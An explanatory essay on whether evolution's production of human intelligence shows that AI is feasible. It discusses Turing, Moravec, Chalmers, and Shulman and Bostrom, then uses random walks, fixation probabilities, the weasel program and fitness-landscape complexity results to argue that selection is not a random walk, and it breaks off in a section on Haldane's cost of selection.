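# Evolution as a blind, slow tinkerer: what comparing natural selection with engineering shows about building AI

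## The argument from evolution to artificial intelligence

The evolutionary argument is about how hard it is to build artificial intelligence (AI). Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight or a plan. People have foresight and can plan, so they should be able to produce something as intelligent as themselves, and in far less time than evolution took. People who make this argument usually have a low opinion of evolution as a designer. The Alignment Forum's *Evolutionary argument for human-level AI*, a wiki entry on a site where researchers discuss AI safety, describes evolution as "extremely slow, random and erratic" and repeats comparisons of it to a drunkard's walk and a "tightly shackled tinkerer".

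The argument from evolution to artificial intelligence is roughly as old as the field. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing proposed writing a program that resembles a child's mind and then educating it. He did not expect the first child machine to be good, so an experimenter would have to teach one, see how well it learned, and then try another. He compared this procedure to evolution, with the machine's structure corresponding to hereditary material, changes in that structure to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection.

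Turing hoped that the procedure would be quicker than evolution. Survival of the fittest is "a slow method for measuring advantages", and an intelligent experimenter should be able to speed it up. The experimenter also does not have to wait for random mutations, since someone who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that would cure it. In the same pages, he still recommended including a random element in learning machines, because random search does well when a problem has many acceptable solutions.

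### Natural selection

Natural selection is the process by which heritable variants that leave more offspring become more common. In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced it to three conditions, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection*: individuals in a population differ, some kinds survive and reproduce at higher rates than others, and offspring resemble their parents in these respects. In one of Darwin's examples, wolves with longer legs run faster, catch more prey and starve less often, so they leave more cubs, and the cubs inherit the long legs. Biologists call a variant's expected number of offspring its fitness, and usually state it relative to the other variants in the population.

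One round of selection changes very little. Complicated organs come from cumulative selection, in which each round starts from the survivors of the last, so small gains add up. Darwin explained the eye this way. A patch of skin that responds to light is already useful, a slightly more sensitive patch is more useful, and after a great many rounds the animal has an eye. The eye is never a goal, because each round keeps whatever happened to help at the time.

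The arithmetic is simple enough to write down. Suppose that a gene comes in two versions, A and a, and that every animal carries two copies. Let $p$ be the share of A in the population and $q = 1 - p$ the share of a. Let $w_D$ be the fitness of animals with two copies of A, $w_H$ the fitness of animals with one copy of each, and $w_R$ the fitness of animals with two copies of a. If the animals mate at random, a copy of A sits beside another A with probability $p$ and beside an a with probability $q$, so the average fitness that goes with a copy of A is $f_A = p\,w_D + q\,w_H$. By the same reasoning the average for a copy of a is $f_a = p\,w_H + q\,w_R$. The share of A in the next generation is then

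$$p' = p \cdot \frac{f_A}{p f_A + q f_a}$$

The denominator is the average fitness of the whole population, so A becomes more common whenever its own average fitness is higher than that. If the three fitnesses are 1.1, 1.05 and 1, and A starts at 1 per cent, it rises to about 1.05 per cent after one generation and reaches half the population after roughly 95. When animals with one copy of each version are the fittest, both versions persist and their proportions eventually stop changing.

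This formula leaves out chance. A long-legged wolf may drown before it breeds, and in a small population a few such accidents can decide which variants survive. Genetic drift is change in the frequency of variants through chance alone. The geneticist Peter Buri published an experiment on it in 1956. Each of his populations consisted of eight male and eight female fruit flies and began with equal shares of two versions of an eye-colour gene, according to a figure in a Macmillan textbook. Buri kept 105 of these populations for 19 generations, according to lecture slides from the University of Mainz (2013). The populations diverged, and many lost one version of the gene entirely. Drift is weaker in large populations, where the accidents tend to cancel out.

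### Fitness landscapes and local optima

In 1932 the geneticist Sewall Wright introduced the fitness landscape, a picture that people on all sides of this subject now use. It is a map of every possible design. Similar designs lie close together, and the height of the ground at each point represents the fitness of the design there.

Computer scientists use the same picture for a search method called hill-climbing. The program starts with any solution, makes a small change, keeps the change if it is an improvement, and repeats until no small change helps. To find a short route through a list of cities, for example, the program can start with the cities in any order and swap two of them whenever that shortens the trip. After many swaps the route is much shorter, and no further swap improves it. The program has then reached a local optimum, a design that no single small change improves. A much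 shorter route may exist, but reaching it would require several changes at once, some of which make the route longer when tried alone.

Natural selection resembles hill-climbing. A variant one mutation away spreads if it is fitter, and selection works against a lineage that would have to pass through less fit forms to reach a higher peak. The resemblance is approximate, because a population occupies many points on the fitness landscape at once, and drift can carry a small population downhill. Wright thought that drift followed by selection could move populations from one peak to another. An engineer can imagine a design on a distant peak and build it directly, which hill-climbing cannot do.

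How useful that option is for intelligence depends on whether a series of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to the human brain, which nobody knows. If it does, evolution needed no foresight to get there, and its success is not very surprising. If good designs are instead separated by worse ones, evolution's success is much harder to explain.

### Moravec and the comparison with flight

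The roboticist Hans Moravec gave the argument its best-known early statement in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976), written while he was at Stanford. He began with octopuses and squid, which have large brains and good eyes, though their last common ancestor with vertebrates was something like a hydra, with only a primitive net of nerves. Birds manage some difficult kinds of learning with brain regions that mammals do not have. Moravec took these cases as signs that intelligence is easier to construct than people often assume.

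The next step in the argument concerns the difficulty of design in general. The number of combinations to search for the best assembly of parts grows exponentially with the number of parts. Designing in stages takes far less effort, because the effort grows exponentially only with the size of each stage and in proportion to the number of stages. With thirty parts and two options for each, a full search covers about a billion combinations, while six stages of five parts need fewer than two hundred trials. The resulting design is somewhat less efficient than the best possible one. Moravec held that this arithmetic applies to evolution just as it does to technology, and concluded that anything that has evolved cannot be impossibly difficult to design.

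Moravec then compared AI with flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before anyone built an aeroplane. In his account, inventors lacked an engine with enough power for its weight. Once they had one, they built crude aircraft, improved them through experience, and within a few decades had machines that far surpassed birds. Moravec thought AI was similarly held back by a lack of computing power. Computers of the day were between a hundred thousand and a million times too slow to match human nervous systems at tasks such as seeing, but he thought the gap could close in ten years and machines might equal humans within the following decade or so.

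That timetable failed. The existence of birds shows that flight is possible, but not when people will achieve it, so the date depended entirely on the second claim, that power was the bottleneck. For flight itself, that claim holds up well. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* imagines a sceptic who objects that evolution needed billions of generations to produce birds, so the year in which engines match the power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle is no guide to the year of the first aeroplane. The historical data accompanying the dialogue count against this objection.

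Researchers disagreed from the start about whether AI was limited by computing power or by ideas. John McCarthy, who named the field, replied to an earlier draft of Moravec's essay in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). McCarthy saw no guarantee that the ideas of the time would yield human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power, and suspected that existing computers could reach it if somebody programmed them well enough. McCarthy also rejected the suggestion that neural networks must be a good design because animals have them, since "not every possibility of design is also a possibility of evolution". The argument is logically sound but did less well as a forecast, because neural networks running on enormous computing power later came to dominate the field. The blog New Savanna (2026) quotes a former member of an Oxford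 research group who spent months crafting clever designs, saw a simple system with far more computing power beat them in 2021, and then found the explanation in Moravec's 1976 essay.

### Chalmers's premises

The philosopher David Chalmers put the argument into premises. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, was mainly concerned with whether machines will design ever more intelligent machines, and needed first to show that there will be AI at all, which for Chalmers means a system at least as intelligent as an average human. One of the two supports for that claim is the prospect of simulating a human brain. The other is the evolutionary argument:

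- (i) Evolution produced intelligence of human level.
- (ii) If evolution did so, then people can produce AI before long.
- (iii) So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

Chalmers counts disasters, lack of interest and deliberate prevention as defeaters, and by "before long" he means within centuries. This makes his conclusion far weaker than Moravec's, as he intended. He also disagreed with Moravec about the bottleneck, which in 2010 seemed to him to be software rather than hardware. He would have been surprised by human-level AI within three decades, but thought it more likely than not before 2100.

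Chalmers listed the ways to resist the argument. One can deny that evolution produced intelligence, or hold that it did so by a process that nobody can replicate mechanically. People might hold the second view because they think a superintelligence intervened, some other nonmechanical process helped, the history was too complex to duplicate, or evolution needed an enormous amount of luck. To sharpen the dispute, Chalmers added "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises. People who believe in intervention or extraordinary luck must then reject premise (i), and premise (ii) becomes more plausible.

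The added words do not address the objection from complexity. Someone who thinks evolution's history was entirely mechanical but too long and complex for anyone to repeat can accept (i) and still reject (ii). The cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky made roughly this argument in a journal symposium on Chalmers's article. According to Awret's (2012) *Introduction* to the symposium, Plotnitsky found that neither brain simulation nor evolution gives good reason to expect AI soon.

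Chalmers (2012), in *The Singularity: A Reply*, granted that hundreds of millions of years of evolution involve much more complexity than the brain they produced. But he argued that engineers do not have to reproduce that history. They need only a process that is similar in the relevant respect, namely that it produces an intelligent system, and it could take a quite different route. Chalmers admitted that he had no conclusive argument that the necessary complexity is within reach, but pointed to what artificial evolution had achieved in its first few decades. His reply depends on what counts as relevant. Someone who thinks the complexity was incidental will accept it, but Plotnitsky presumably would not.

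### Two versions of the argument

Chalmers's statement about a different route covers both a different course of artificial evolution and ordinary engineering that has nothing to do with evolution. Writing on the blog Rationally Speaking (2009), the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci complained that an earlier talk by Chalmers confused natural selection, artificial selection, physical evolution and virtual evolution. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, removed much of the confusion by splitting the argument in two.

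They called the first version the argument from problem difficulty. It uses evolution only as evidence about how hard the problem is:

- 1′. Evolution produced human intelligence.
- 2′. If it did, then producing human intelligence is "non-hard" for evolutionary processes.
- 3′. If this is non-hard for evolutionary processes, then building human-level machine intelligence is not extremely difficult for engineers.
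- 4′. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before too long.
- 5′. So engineers will produce human-level machine intelligence before long.

"Non-hard" means roughly that evolution can produce human-level intelligence by gradual improvement on most planets with life, without extraordinary luck. Shulman and Bostrom regarded 1′ as well established and were willing to grant 4′. One objection to premise 2′ is that evolution may have been lucky on Earth, and that intelligent observers would exist only on the lucky planets.

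The second version, the argument from evolutionary algorithms, is based on running evolution again on a computer. An evolutionary algorithm is a computer search that repeatedly varies candidate solutions and keeps the better ones. This version keeps 1′ and 2′ but replaces 3′ with 3″, the premise that computers will soon be fast enough to supply, within a human timescale, as much cumulative selection as the evolution of intelligence required. The conclusion is that such a search will produce results comparable to some of evolution's, including human-level intelligence.

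The two versions fail in different ways. Premise 3″ is a claim about amounts of computation, which one can try to estimate. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that a century of steady growth in computing power would not be enough without large savings from smarter search. If 3″ is false, the first version is unaffected, because an engineer who finds a better method than evolution does not need as much computation as evolution used. Premise 3′ is a non-quantitative judgment about how engineers compare with blind search, and the whole first version depends on it.

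Shulman and Bostrom warned that 3′ can easily beg the question, because it needs a reason to think that engineers can solve a problem that blind search solved. The reason might be that human problem-solving keeps improving, or that AI researchers are good at finding clever new methods. But the evidence for this has to come from outside the evolutionary argument, and anyone who assumes it without evidence has assumed most of the conclusion. On the other hand, if researchers can solve even problems that defeat blind evolution, they will build human-level AI no matter how hard intelligence was to evolve, and the argument becomes, in Shulman and Bostrom's word, "otiose".

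So the argument is useful only to people in the middle, who think that engineers can usually match what evolution achieves without great luck but doubt that they could solve much harder problems. This view seems reasonable, and anyone who holds it should become a good deal more confident about AI on learning that intelligence was not hard to evolve. But the view needs a track record to support it, and flight is a single case, which Moravec picked after engineers had already succeeded. A fair record would also include the evolved abilities that engineers have tried and failed to match.

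In his 2012 reply, Chalmers was similarly cautious. He still thought the evolutionary argument was worth taking seriously, but doubts about complexity and luck were enough for him to give it "a secondary role" and rely mainly on brain simulation.

### The drunkard and the tinkerer

The two popular images of evolution, the drunkard and the tinkerer, come from writing about subjects other than AI. The drunkard in the Alignment Forum entry comes from Leonard Mlodinow's *The Drunkard's Walk* (2008), a popular book about chance in everyday life. The tinkerer comes from the philosophers Russell Powell and Allen Buchanan, and an older wording on LessWrong quotes more of their phrase, "morally blind, fickle, and tightly shackled". In *Breaking evolution's chains* (2011), which is about human genetic enhancement, they attacked the idea that natural selection is a master engineer whose work people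 should leave alone, and argued that deliberate genetic modification would be more efficient and more reliable. Their genetic engineers start from a working human body, which is much easier than building a mind from nothing.

The images conflate at least five claims: that evolution is random, is slow, is blind, can only rework existing parts, and produces poor results. Any of these can be true while the others are false, and not all of them support the evolutionary argument.

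The argument from evolution to artificial intelligence would fail if evolution were literally random. If evolution had reached the human brain by a drunkard's walk, a path in which each step goes in a random direction, the result would be a fluke, and a fluke is no evidence that a problem is easy. The argument therefore depends on the brain having evolved mostly through selection.

Turing had evolution's slowness and blindness in mind, but a process can be blind without being slow. The hill-climbing program in the cities example is as blind as evolution, since it tries swaps without predicting which will help, yet it finishes a short list of cities in well under a second. Evolution may be slow mainly because each trial takes an animal's lifetime. In that case, faster trials would help engineers even if they were just as blind. If evolution is instead slow because it wastes most of its trials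 on changes that a thoughtful designer would never attempt, engineers need foresight, because faster hardware alone would still waste those trials.

The restriction to existing parts is also a separate limitation. The biologist François Jacob, whose 1977 lecture made the tinkerer famous, meant a maker who uses whatever is at hand. Even a maker with excellent foresight could be restricted in this way.

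Even a slow, blind process can produce a superb design if it runs for long enough. The last claim, that evolution's results are poor, also bears on the argument differently from the rest, because it concerns the design that engineers have to match rather than the method evolution used to produce it. Matching the human brain may be fairly easy if it is clumsily designed. But if it is close to the best that physics allows, engineers could be much better designers than evolution and still need a long time to match it.

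## How natural selection differs from a random walk

The book behind the drunkard comparison, Mlodinow's *The Drunkard's Walk* (2008), is weak support for a claim about biology. Its ten chapters cover topics such as casinos, medical screening, measurement error and the careers of Bruce Willis and Bill Gates, and none is presented as being about evolution. According to the Science News review *The Drunkard's Walk*, the phrase ends up as a metaphor for how people move through life. But it is also a mathematical term that fits the motion of a molecule bouncing off other molecules, as The Austin Chronicle's *Book Review* (2008) explained, and the mathematics is precise enough to check against biology.

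### A fair coin and a loaded one

In the simplest random walk, a drunkard tosses a fair coin before each step, then goes one pace right for heads and one pace left for tails. Write $x_1, x_2, \dots, x_n$ for the steps, each of which is $+1$ or $-1$, and $S_n$ for his position after $n$ of them. The average of $S_n$ over many walks is zero, because he is as likely to finish on the left as on the right. To find how far away he finishes, square the position:

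$$S_n^2 = \sum_{i} x_i^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} x_i x_j$$

Each $x_i^2$ equals 1, so the first sum is $n$. Each product $x_i x_j$ is $+1$ half the time and $-1$ the other half, so the second sum averages zero. The average squared distance is therefore $n$, and the typical distance is about $\sqrt{n}$. Quanta Magazine (2016) published a less formal argument for the same rule.

After 10,000 steps, the drunkard is typically about 100 steps from where he began, and after a million, about 1,000. The statistician Karl Pearson, who named the random walk in 1905, remarked that the most likely place to find a drunk man in open country is near his starting point.

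If the coin is slightly loaded, so that it comes up heads 50.5 per cent of the time, the drunkard gains an average of 0.01 paces per step. After $n$ steps, his position still scatters by about $\sqrt{n}$ paces around the average.

| Steps | Average advance | Scatter |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |

Over a hundred steps, nobody could tell this man from an ordinary drunkard. After 10,000 steps, he still has about one chance in six of being behind his starting point, and after a million he has practically none. In general, an average gain of $b$ per step overtakes the random scatter after about $1/b^2$ steps. A bias ten times weaker still overtakes it, but takes a hundred times as many steps.

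Evolution is much more like a loaded coin than a fair one. Mutations arise regardless of whether they help the organism (although some kinds are more common than others), but a helpful one is more likely to last.

### What happens to a new mutation

A mutation reaches fixation when every copy of the gene in the population carries it. A population of $N = 10{,}000$ animals has $2N = 20{,}000$ copies of each gene. In every generation some copies leave no descendants, so eventually all the copies in the population will descend from a single one of today's 20,000. A neutral mutation does not affect fitness, so the copy that carries it is as likely as any other to be that ancestor. Its chance of fixation is therefore $1/(2N)$, or 1 in 20,000.

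Suppose instead that the mutation raises its carriers' fitness by a fraction $s = 0.01$. A copy of it then leaves an average of $1 + s$ copies in the next generation, and the actual number varies by chance. Let $x$ be the probability that its line of descent never dies out. The line dies out only if the lines of all its daughter copies do. If the number of daughters follows a Poisson distribution, the usual one for counts of independent events, this means that

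$$1 - x = e^{-(1+s)x}$$

For small $s$ the solution is close to $x = 2s$, a result the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane published in 1927. Here it comes to 2 per cent, 400 times the chance for a neutral mutation.

It also means that about 98 per cent of these beneficial mutations disappear, most of them early, when so few animals carry them that a few accidents can eliminate them. Once a mutation reaches 200 copies, 1 per cent of the total, its chance of eventual fixation is about 98 per cent. Luck therefore strongly affects whether any particular improvement spreads, but has much less effect on whether improvements accumulate when they keep arising.

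Harmful mutations have far worse prospects. In 1962 the geneticist Motoo Kimura published a formula that covers both kinds:

$$P = \frac{1 - e^{-2s}}{1 - e^{-4Ns}}$$

The formula assumes random mating and that two copies of a mutation have twice the effect of one. For a mutation with a one per cent disadvantage ($s = -0.01$), it gives a probability below 1 in $10^{175}$ of becoming permanent. In a population of this size, mutations with a one per cent advantage regularly become permanent, while equally large disadvantages almost never do.

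A random walk is a fair model when the mutation's advantage $s$ is very small. If $s$ is much less than $1/(4N)$, which is 1 in 40,000 here, drift outweighs selection and the mutation fares about as well as a neutral one. Much of the change in DNA sequences over time happens this way. But changes that do not affect fitness do not explain how animals evolved eyes or brains.

### Gould's drunkard

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould compared evolution to a drunkard in *Full House* (1996), but he was making a narrower point about complexity. JL retells the story in the blog post *Has biological progress had too much to drink?* A man staggers out of a bar, taking steps at random, with the wall of the bar on one side and the gutter on the other. The wall stops him, so if he staggers for long enough he will end up in the gutter without trying to. The wall stands for the least complexity that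 a living thing can have. Life began beside it, so even changes with no preferred direction would eventually produce some complex organisms.

Suppose a million drunkards leave the bar and take a million steps each. Each step is equally likely to go toward the wall or away from it, and the wall turns back anyone who reaches it. The drunkards' average distance from the wall will be about 800 paces, and the furthest will be nearly 5,000 paces away. Someone who watched only the furthest one would conclude that he had been walking away from the wall on purpose. Gould thought people make this mistake when they line up bacteria, ferns, dinosaurs, dogs and humans and see progress, even though most organisms are still bacteria.

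Gould's argument is about which way complexity moves across all the branches of life. It doesn't explain how any one organism got its parts, and selection can cause the individual steps in his random walk. *Distinguishing Biological Trends from Adaptation* (Mix, 2022) describes the random models of the history of life that David Raup, Gould and two colleagues built in 1973. These models included natural selection in every generation but let its direction change at random over longer periods. If selection favours large bodies in a cold period and small ones in the warm period that follows, body size can follow a random walk over millions of years, even though selection was strong the whole time.

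Palaeontologists have tried to distinguish trends that wander from trends that have a direction. In 1994 the biologist Daniel McShea called a trend driven if most lineages tend to move the same way, and passive if lineages move in various directions and the average rises only because of, for example, a lower limit. One test is whether the minimum rises along with the maximum, as it usually does in a driven trend. Another is whether a group far from the limit has a skewed distribution, since the limit can't explain skew there. The best test is to compare many ancestors with their descendants and count the increases and decreases, but fossils seldom allow it.

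The results depend on the group. Horses used to be the standard example of steady growth in body size, but according to the palaeontologist Bruce MacFadden they stayed between about 10 and 50 kilograms from 55 million to 20 million years ago. After that, some lineages grew, some stayed much the same and some shrank. A trend can also be partly passive and partly driven. Wang (2001), in *Quantifying Passive and Driven Large-Scale Evolutionary Trends*, developed a way to separate the two parts and applied it to the size of fossil rodents and the muscles of brachiopods, a group of shellfish. Mix criticizes McShea's terms for going straight to causes, when much has to be worked out between finding a pattern in the fossils and identifying its cause.

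McShea used intelligence in primates as an illustration. If the trend towards higher intelligence is driven, we should expect further increases, but if it is passive, the most intelligent species are as likely to lose intelligence as to gain it. The type of trend therefore affects how often we should expect evolution to produce something like a human. In either case, a random walk does not explain how a working brain evolved.

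### The weasel program

The loaded coin explains how a single improvement spreads, but a complicated organ needs many improvements, each added to the ones before. The biologist Richard Dawkins wrote a small program to show the effect of accumulating improvements, and described it in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986). Its target was a line from *Hamlet*, METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL, which has 28 characters including the spaces. With 26 letters and a space, there are $27^{28}$ possible strings, or about $10^{40}$, so typing whole strings at random has practically no chance of producing the line. Dawkins's program started from a random string, made many copies with occasional errors, picked the copy that most resembled the target, and repeated the process from that copy. It reached the target in a few dozen generations.

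Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, analyses a version so simple that nothing even reproduces. A combination lock has 23 wheels, one for each letter of the phrase without its spaces, and someone spins the wheels once a second. Let $L$ be the number of wheels, $b$ the number of letters on each, and $p = 1/b$ the chance that a given wheel comes up right in one spin. If all the wheels have to come right in the same spin, the expected number of spins is

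$$T_{\text{random}} = b^L$$

With 26 letters and 23 wheels, that takes about $10^{25}$ years. Now let each wheel stay where it is once it shows the correct letter. In the worst case the wheels have to come right one after another in a fixed order, and then

$$T_{\text{ordered}} = \frac{L}{p} - (L - 1)$$

which is about ten minutes. If they can come right in any order, the time is roughly

$$T_{\text{unordered}} \approx \frac{\ln L + \gamma}{p}$$

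where $\gamma$ is a constant of about 0.58. This works out at a minute and a half.

Adding more searchers does little for the random method. A billion random trials are enough to find a sequence of about six letters, and a billion individuals making a billion trials each would get to about twelve. Arthur also points out that the cumulative method needs reasonably reliable memory. If wheels that are already right slip too often, the search loses letters as fast as it gains them and becomes effectively random.

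The obvious flaw in the weasel program is that it compares every string with a target phrase Dawkins chose beforehand. Evolution has no distant goal to measure animals against, as Dawkins himself acknowledged. Arthur replies that the model is meant to address, in hindsight, how long something as unlikely as an eye would take to arise from simple beginnings. For that purpose, the target represents the top of a fitness landscape with one peak.

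That is a reasonable answer, but it reveals a stronger assumption, which is that every correct letter in the weasel program is an improvement by itself, however garbled the rest of the string is. In Arthur's example of how this can fail, turning HEAD into TAIL one letter at a time takes four changes if any string is allowed, but five if every stage has to be an English word (HEAL, TEAL, TELL, TALL, TAIL). For other pairs of words, the route may be extremely long or may not exist. The weasel program shows how powerful selection is when every step towards the goal is an improvement, but it cannot show how often this is true for living things.

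### How long a search takes

Mathematicians and computer scientists have tried to generalize the comparison by asking how search time grows with the size of the problem. They distinguish polynomial growth, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$, from exponential growth, such as $2^n$. When $n$ is 1,000, $n^3$ is a billion and $2^n$ is about $10^{301}$. Solving a large problem may be slow in polynomial time, but it is practically impossible in exponential time.

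Gregory Chaitin proposed a toy model in which the organisms are computer programs. They start from an empty string and evolve better and better approximations of $\Omega$, the probability that a randomly chosen program eventually stops. No program can work out all the digits of $\Omega$, so the approximations can always improve. *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution and Emergence* (2016) describes another version, in which the programs approximate the busy beaver function, which grows faster than any function a computer can calculate.

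*On Quantum Effects in a Theory of Biological Evolution* (2011) gives Chaitin's three results for the number of mutations needed to reach an organism of size $N$. Trying every possible organism takes about $2^N$ mutations. A designer who picks the right mutations in the right order needs about $N$, and cumulative evolution needs between $N^2$ and $N^3$. If $N$ is 1,000, the designer needs about a thousand mutations and evolution needs between a million and a billion, ignoring constant factors. In this model, selection therefore needs far fewer mutations than blind search, but a thousand to a million times more than a designer with foresight.

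The evolutionary argument can't use that last factor as an estimate of how much faster engineers are than evolution, because Chaitin's designer already knows $\Omega$. No human engineer starts with the answer, so $N$ is the least that anyone could need.

The model's mutations are also much more powerful than swapping one letter of DNA, because each is a randomly generated program that can rewrite the organism. *Algorithmically probable mutations reproduce aspects of evolution* (2017) notes that the process would take exponential time if mutations came from a uniform distribution. The speed therefore comes only partly from selection and partly from the choice of mutations. No computer could run the original model in full, because its course depends on quantities that cannot be computed. Felipe Abrahão later removed that difficulty by limiting the programs' running time. *Emergence and algorithmic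 information dynamics of systems and observers* (2021) reports that the number of mutations then grows roughly as $n^2(\log n)^2$.

### Flat ground

Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues (2014), in *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation*, reached a much more pessimistic result. They asked how long a population takes to discover a DNA sequence with a new function, and how that time grows with the sequence's length $L$. In their basic model, each mutation spreads or vanishes before the next arises. The target is any sequence close enough to some ideal one, and all sequences outside the target region have the same fitness. They proved that the expected time grows exponentially with $L$ unless the target region is wide enough to include sequences that differ from the ideal at three quarters of their positions. A random sequence differs from the ideal by about that much, because DNA has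 four letters.

Suppose that a sequence has 1,000 letters and 100 of them are wrong. A random mutation has a 1 in 10 chance of hitting a wrong letter, and then a 1 in 3 chance of changing it to the right one, so 1 mutation in 30 is a step closer to the goal. Nine in ten mutations damage a letter that was already right. Without selection, steps away from the goal are therefore 27 times as common as steps towards it, so reaching it takes far longer than it would if both were equally likely.

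Chatterjee and colleagues showed that several apparent shortcuts do not help enough. The search still takes exponential time even if it starts a few steps from the target. When it starts far away, running many independent searches at once still leaves almost no chance of success in a reasonable time. Recombination, the mixing of genes from two parents, speeds up the search by at most a factor proportional to $L$. Having many targets scattered at random through the space of sequences may not be enough either.

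Since new functions do evolve, Chatterjee and colleagues looked for a process that avoids the problem. They proposed that gene duplication and similar accidents keep producing fresh starting sequences that are a small, fixed number of mutations from the target. Most of these sequences drift away, but with enough attempts one mutates straight to it. For a sequence of 1,000 letters with two wrong, the first mutation is a correct repair with probability 2 in 3,000 and the second with probability 1 in 3,000. That is 1 chance in 4.5 million per attempt, but bacteria exist in very large numbers. The number of attempts needed grows only polynomially with $L$. *Tinkering evolution*, a summary from ISTA, the Austrian institute where two of them worked, explains that a new problem is easier when evolution has already solved a similar one.

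In *A critique of Chatterjee et al., The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation* (2014), the biologist Claus Wilke argued that the exponential time follows directly from surrounding the peaks with flat ground, where there are no fitness differences for selection to act on. He thought Chatterjee et al.'s paper amounted to saying that evolution succeeds on landscapes where it can succeed. On a perfectly smooth landscape with one peak, the time is logarithmic, as Herbert Wilf and Warren Ewens showed in 2010. (The same logarithm appears in the combination lock when the wheels can be set correctly in any order.) Wilke wrote that mathematical models can produce almost any search time, so which of them describes nature is an empirical question.

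Wilke is right that the result depends mostly on assuming a flat landscape, although Chatterjee and colleagues also proved a similar result for one kind of sloping landscape. The charge of tautology seems too harsh, because they named a specific condition, repeated starts from near the target, and proposed testing it in the laboratory by damaging a known gene with a few mutations and counting the attempts needed to recover its function.

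### Slopes that never end

The computer scientist Artem Kaznatcheev found that even on fitness landscapes where there is always a way up, natural selection can take far too long to climb.

Kaznatcheev used the NK model, in which a genotype has $N$ sites and each site's contribution to fitness depends on its own state and the states of $K$ other sites. When $K$ is zero, the sites act independently and the landscape has a single smooth peak. Srivastava, Bank and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* that such a peak is easy to reach. A population $d$ mutations away can acquire them in any order, so there are $d!$ direct routes, all uphill the whole way. For ten mutations, that is about 3.6 million routes.

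Even a little interaction between genes can make a local peak take exponentially long to reach. *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes* (Kaznatcheev, 2013) proved that with $K = 2$, some landscapes have starting points from which every uphill path is exponentially long. It also proved, under the standard but unproved assumption that some problems of finding a local optimum have no polynomial-time solution, that no evolutionary process, known or undiscovered, can reach a local peak in polynomial time on all landscapes with $K = 2$.

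A population on one of Kaznatcheev's hard landscapes never reaches a peak, and its fitness can keep rising more or less indefinitely. Sewall Wright worried about a different problem, that populations would get stuck on low peaks. The University of Oxford's *New research using theoretical computer science to understand evolution*, a notice of Kaznatcheev's 2019 paper on the subject, compares the landscape to a maze. It adds that selection would weaken slowly over time on such a landscape, which is consistent with long-running evolution experiments. *Representing fitness landscapes by valued constraints* (2019) describes the hardness of these landscapes as an ultimate constraint that stops evolution from settling down and so keeps it open-ended.

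These results concern the worst case. Kaznatcheev proved that hard landscapes exist, but the proof doesn't establish how many real ones are hard. The broader result applies to engineers too, because it rests on the difficulty of the problem itself. Even a computer cleverly programmed to look for a peak would have the same trouble. An engineer might still do well by settling for a good design below the peak, as evolution does.

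### Typing at random

People who reject evolution have long used the random walk as an argument against it. The astronomer Fred Hoyle compared the origin of higher life forms to a tornado assembling a Boeing 747 from a junkyard. The mathematician Granville Sewell makes a more careful version of the argument in *A Mathematician's View of Evolution* (2000). He imagines a billion engineers who each type one random character per second for 4.5 billion years, the age of the Earth, and concludes that there is virtually no chance that any of them would produce a given 20-character improvement to a computer program.

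The arithmetic is correct. Together the engineers would type about $10^{26}$ characters, and even with only 26 letters on the keyboard there are about $2 \times 10^{28}$ strings of length 20. But the calculation, like the picture of evolution as a drunkard, leaves out selection between one step and the next. One typist who could keep each correct letter would need less than ten minutes. In *Evolution and Design* (2005), the chemist Peter Schuster made this point with a genome of a million letters. A random search for one particular genome takes about $10^{600{,}000}$ trials, while a search in which every correct change brings an advantage takes at most three million steps.

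Sewell knew about cumulative selection, but he mainly argues that it would not help. In his experience, major improvements to a program require hundreds of lines that depend on one another, and none of them does anything useful alone. In other words, he thinks the landscape is mostly flat. Schuster compares that extreme to a golf course with a single hole, and the opposite extreme to a funnel that the ball rolls into from any starting point. He thinks real landscapes are neither, and that biologists do not know them well enough to make a good estimate.

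Still, there is some evidence against Sewell. A random change to a program written by people usually breaks it or does nothing of interest, but genomes tolerate random changes better. Srivastava and colleagues review work on large connected networks of genotypes that all produce the same phenotype, so a lineage can change much of its DNA while keeping its phenotype, and come within reach of new forms along the way. Wilke cites experiments with bacteria and with simulated organisms in which complex new functions evolved within a few thousand generations, and an estimate that 18 human genes have arisen from non-coding DNA since the split from chimpanzees. None of these is as complicated as an eye, but Sewell meant his argument to rule out all new features made of interdependent parts.

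William Dembski, an advocate of intelligent design, tried to reach Sewell's conclusion from the "no free lunch" theorems of machine learning. These theorems show that all search methods do equally badly when averaged over every possible landscape, so on average selection is no better than guessing. Wilke answers that evolution takes place on biological landscapes rather than every possible one, and biological landscapes tend to be smooth enough to climb.

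Some people call evolution a drunkard to argue that AI will be easy. Sewell describes evolution in much the same way but draws the opposite conclusion. Sewell's conclusion follows better from that description, since a random typist would almost certainly never have produced a brain.

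## How fast selection can work

Selection works through differences in how many offspring individuals leave, and no animal can leave an unlimited number. If each pair produces four young, the species can lose at most half of them in each generation without shrinking. Since the 1950s, biologists have tried to use this fact to calculate a limit on the speed of evolution, but their answers differ by factors of thousands.

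### Haldane's cost of selection

In 1957 J. B. S. Haldane worked out how many deaths it takes for a better version of a gene to replace a worse one. He counted organisms that die or fail to breed because they carry the worse version. Haldane found that the total number of these selective deaths hardly depends on the strength of selection, unless selection is very intense, because stronger selection removes more carriers per generation but completes the replacement in fewer generations.

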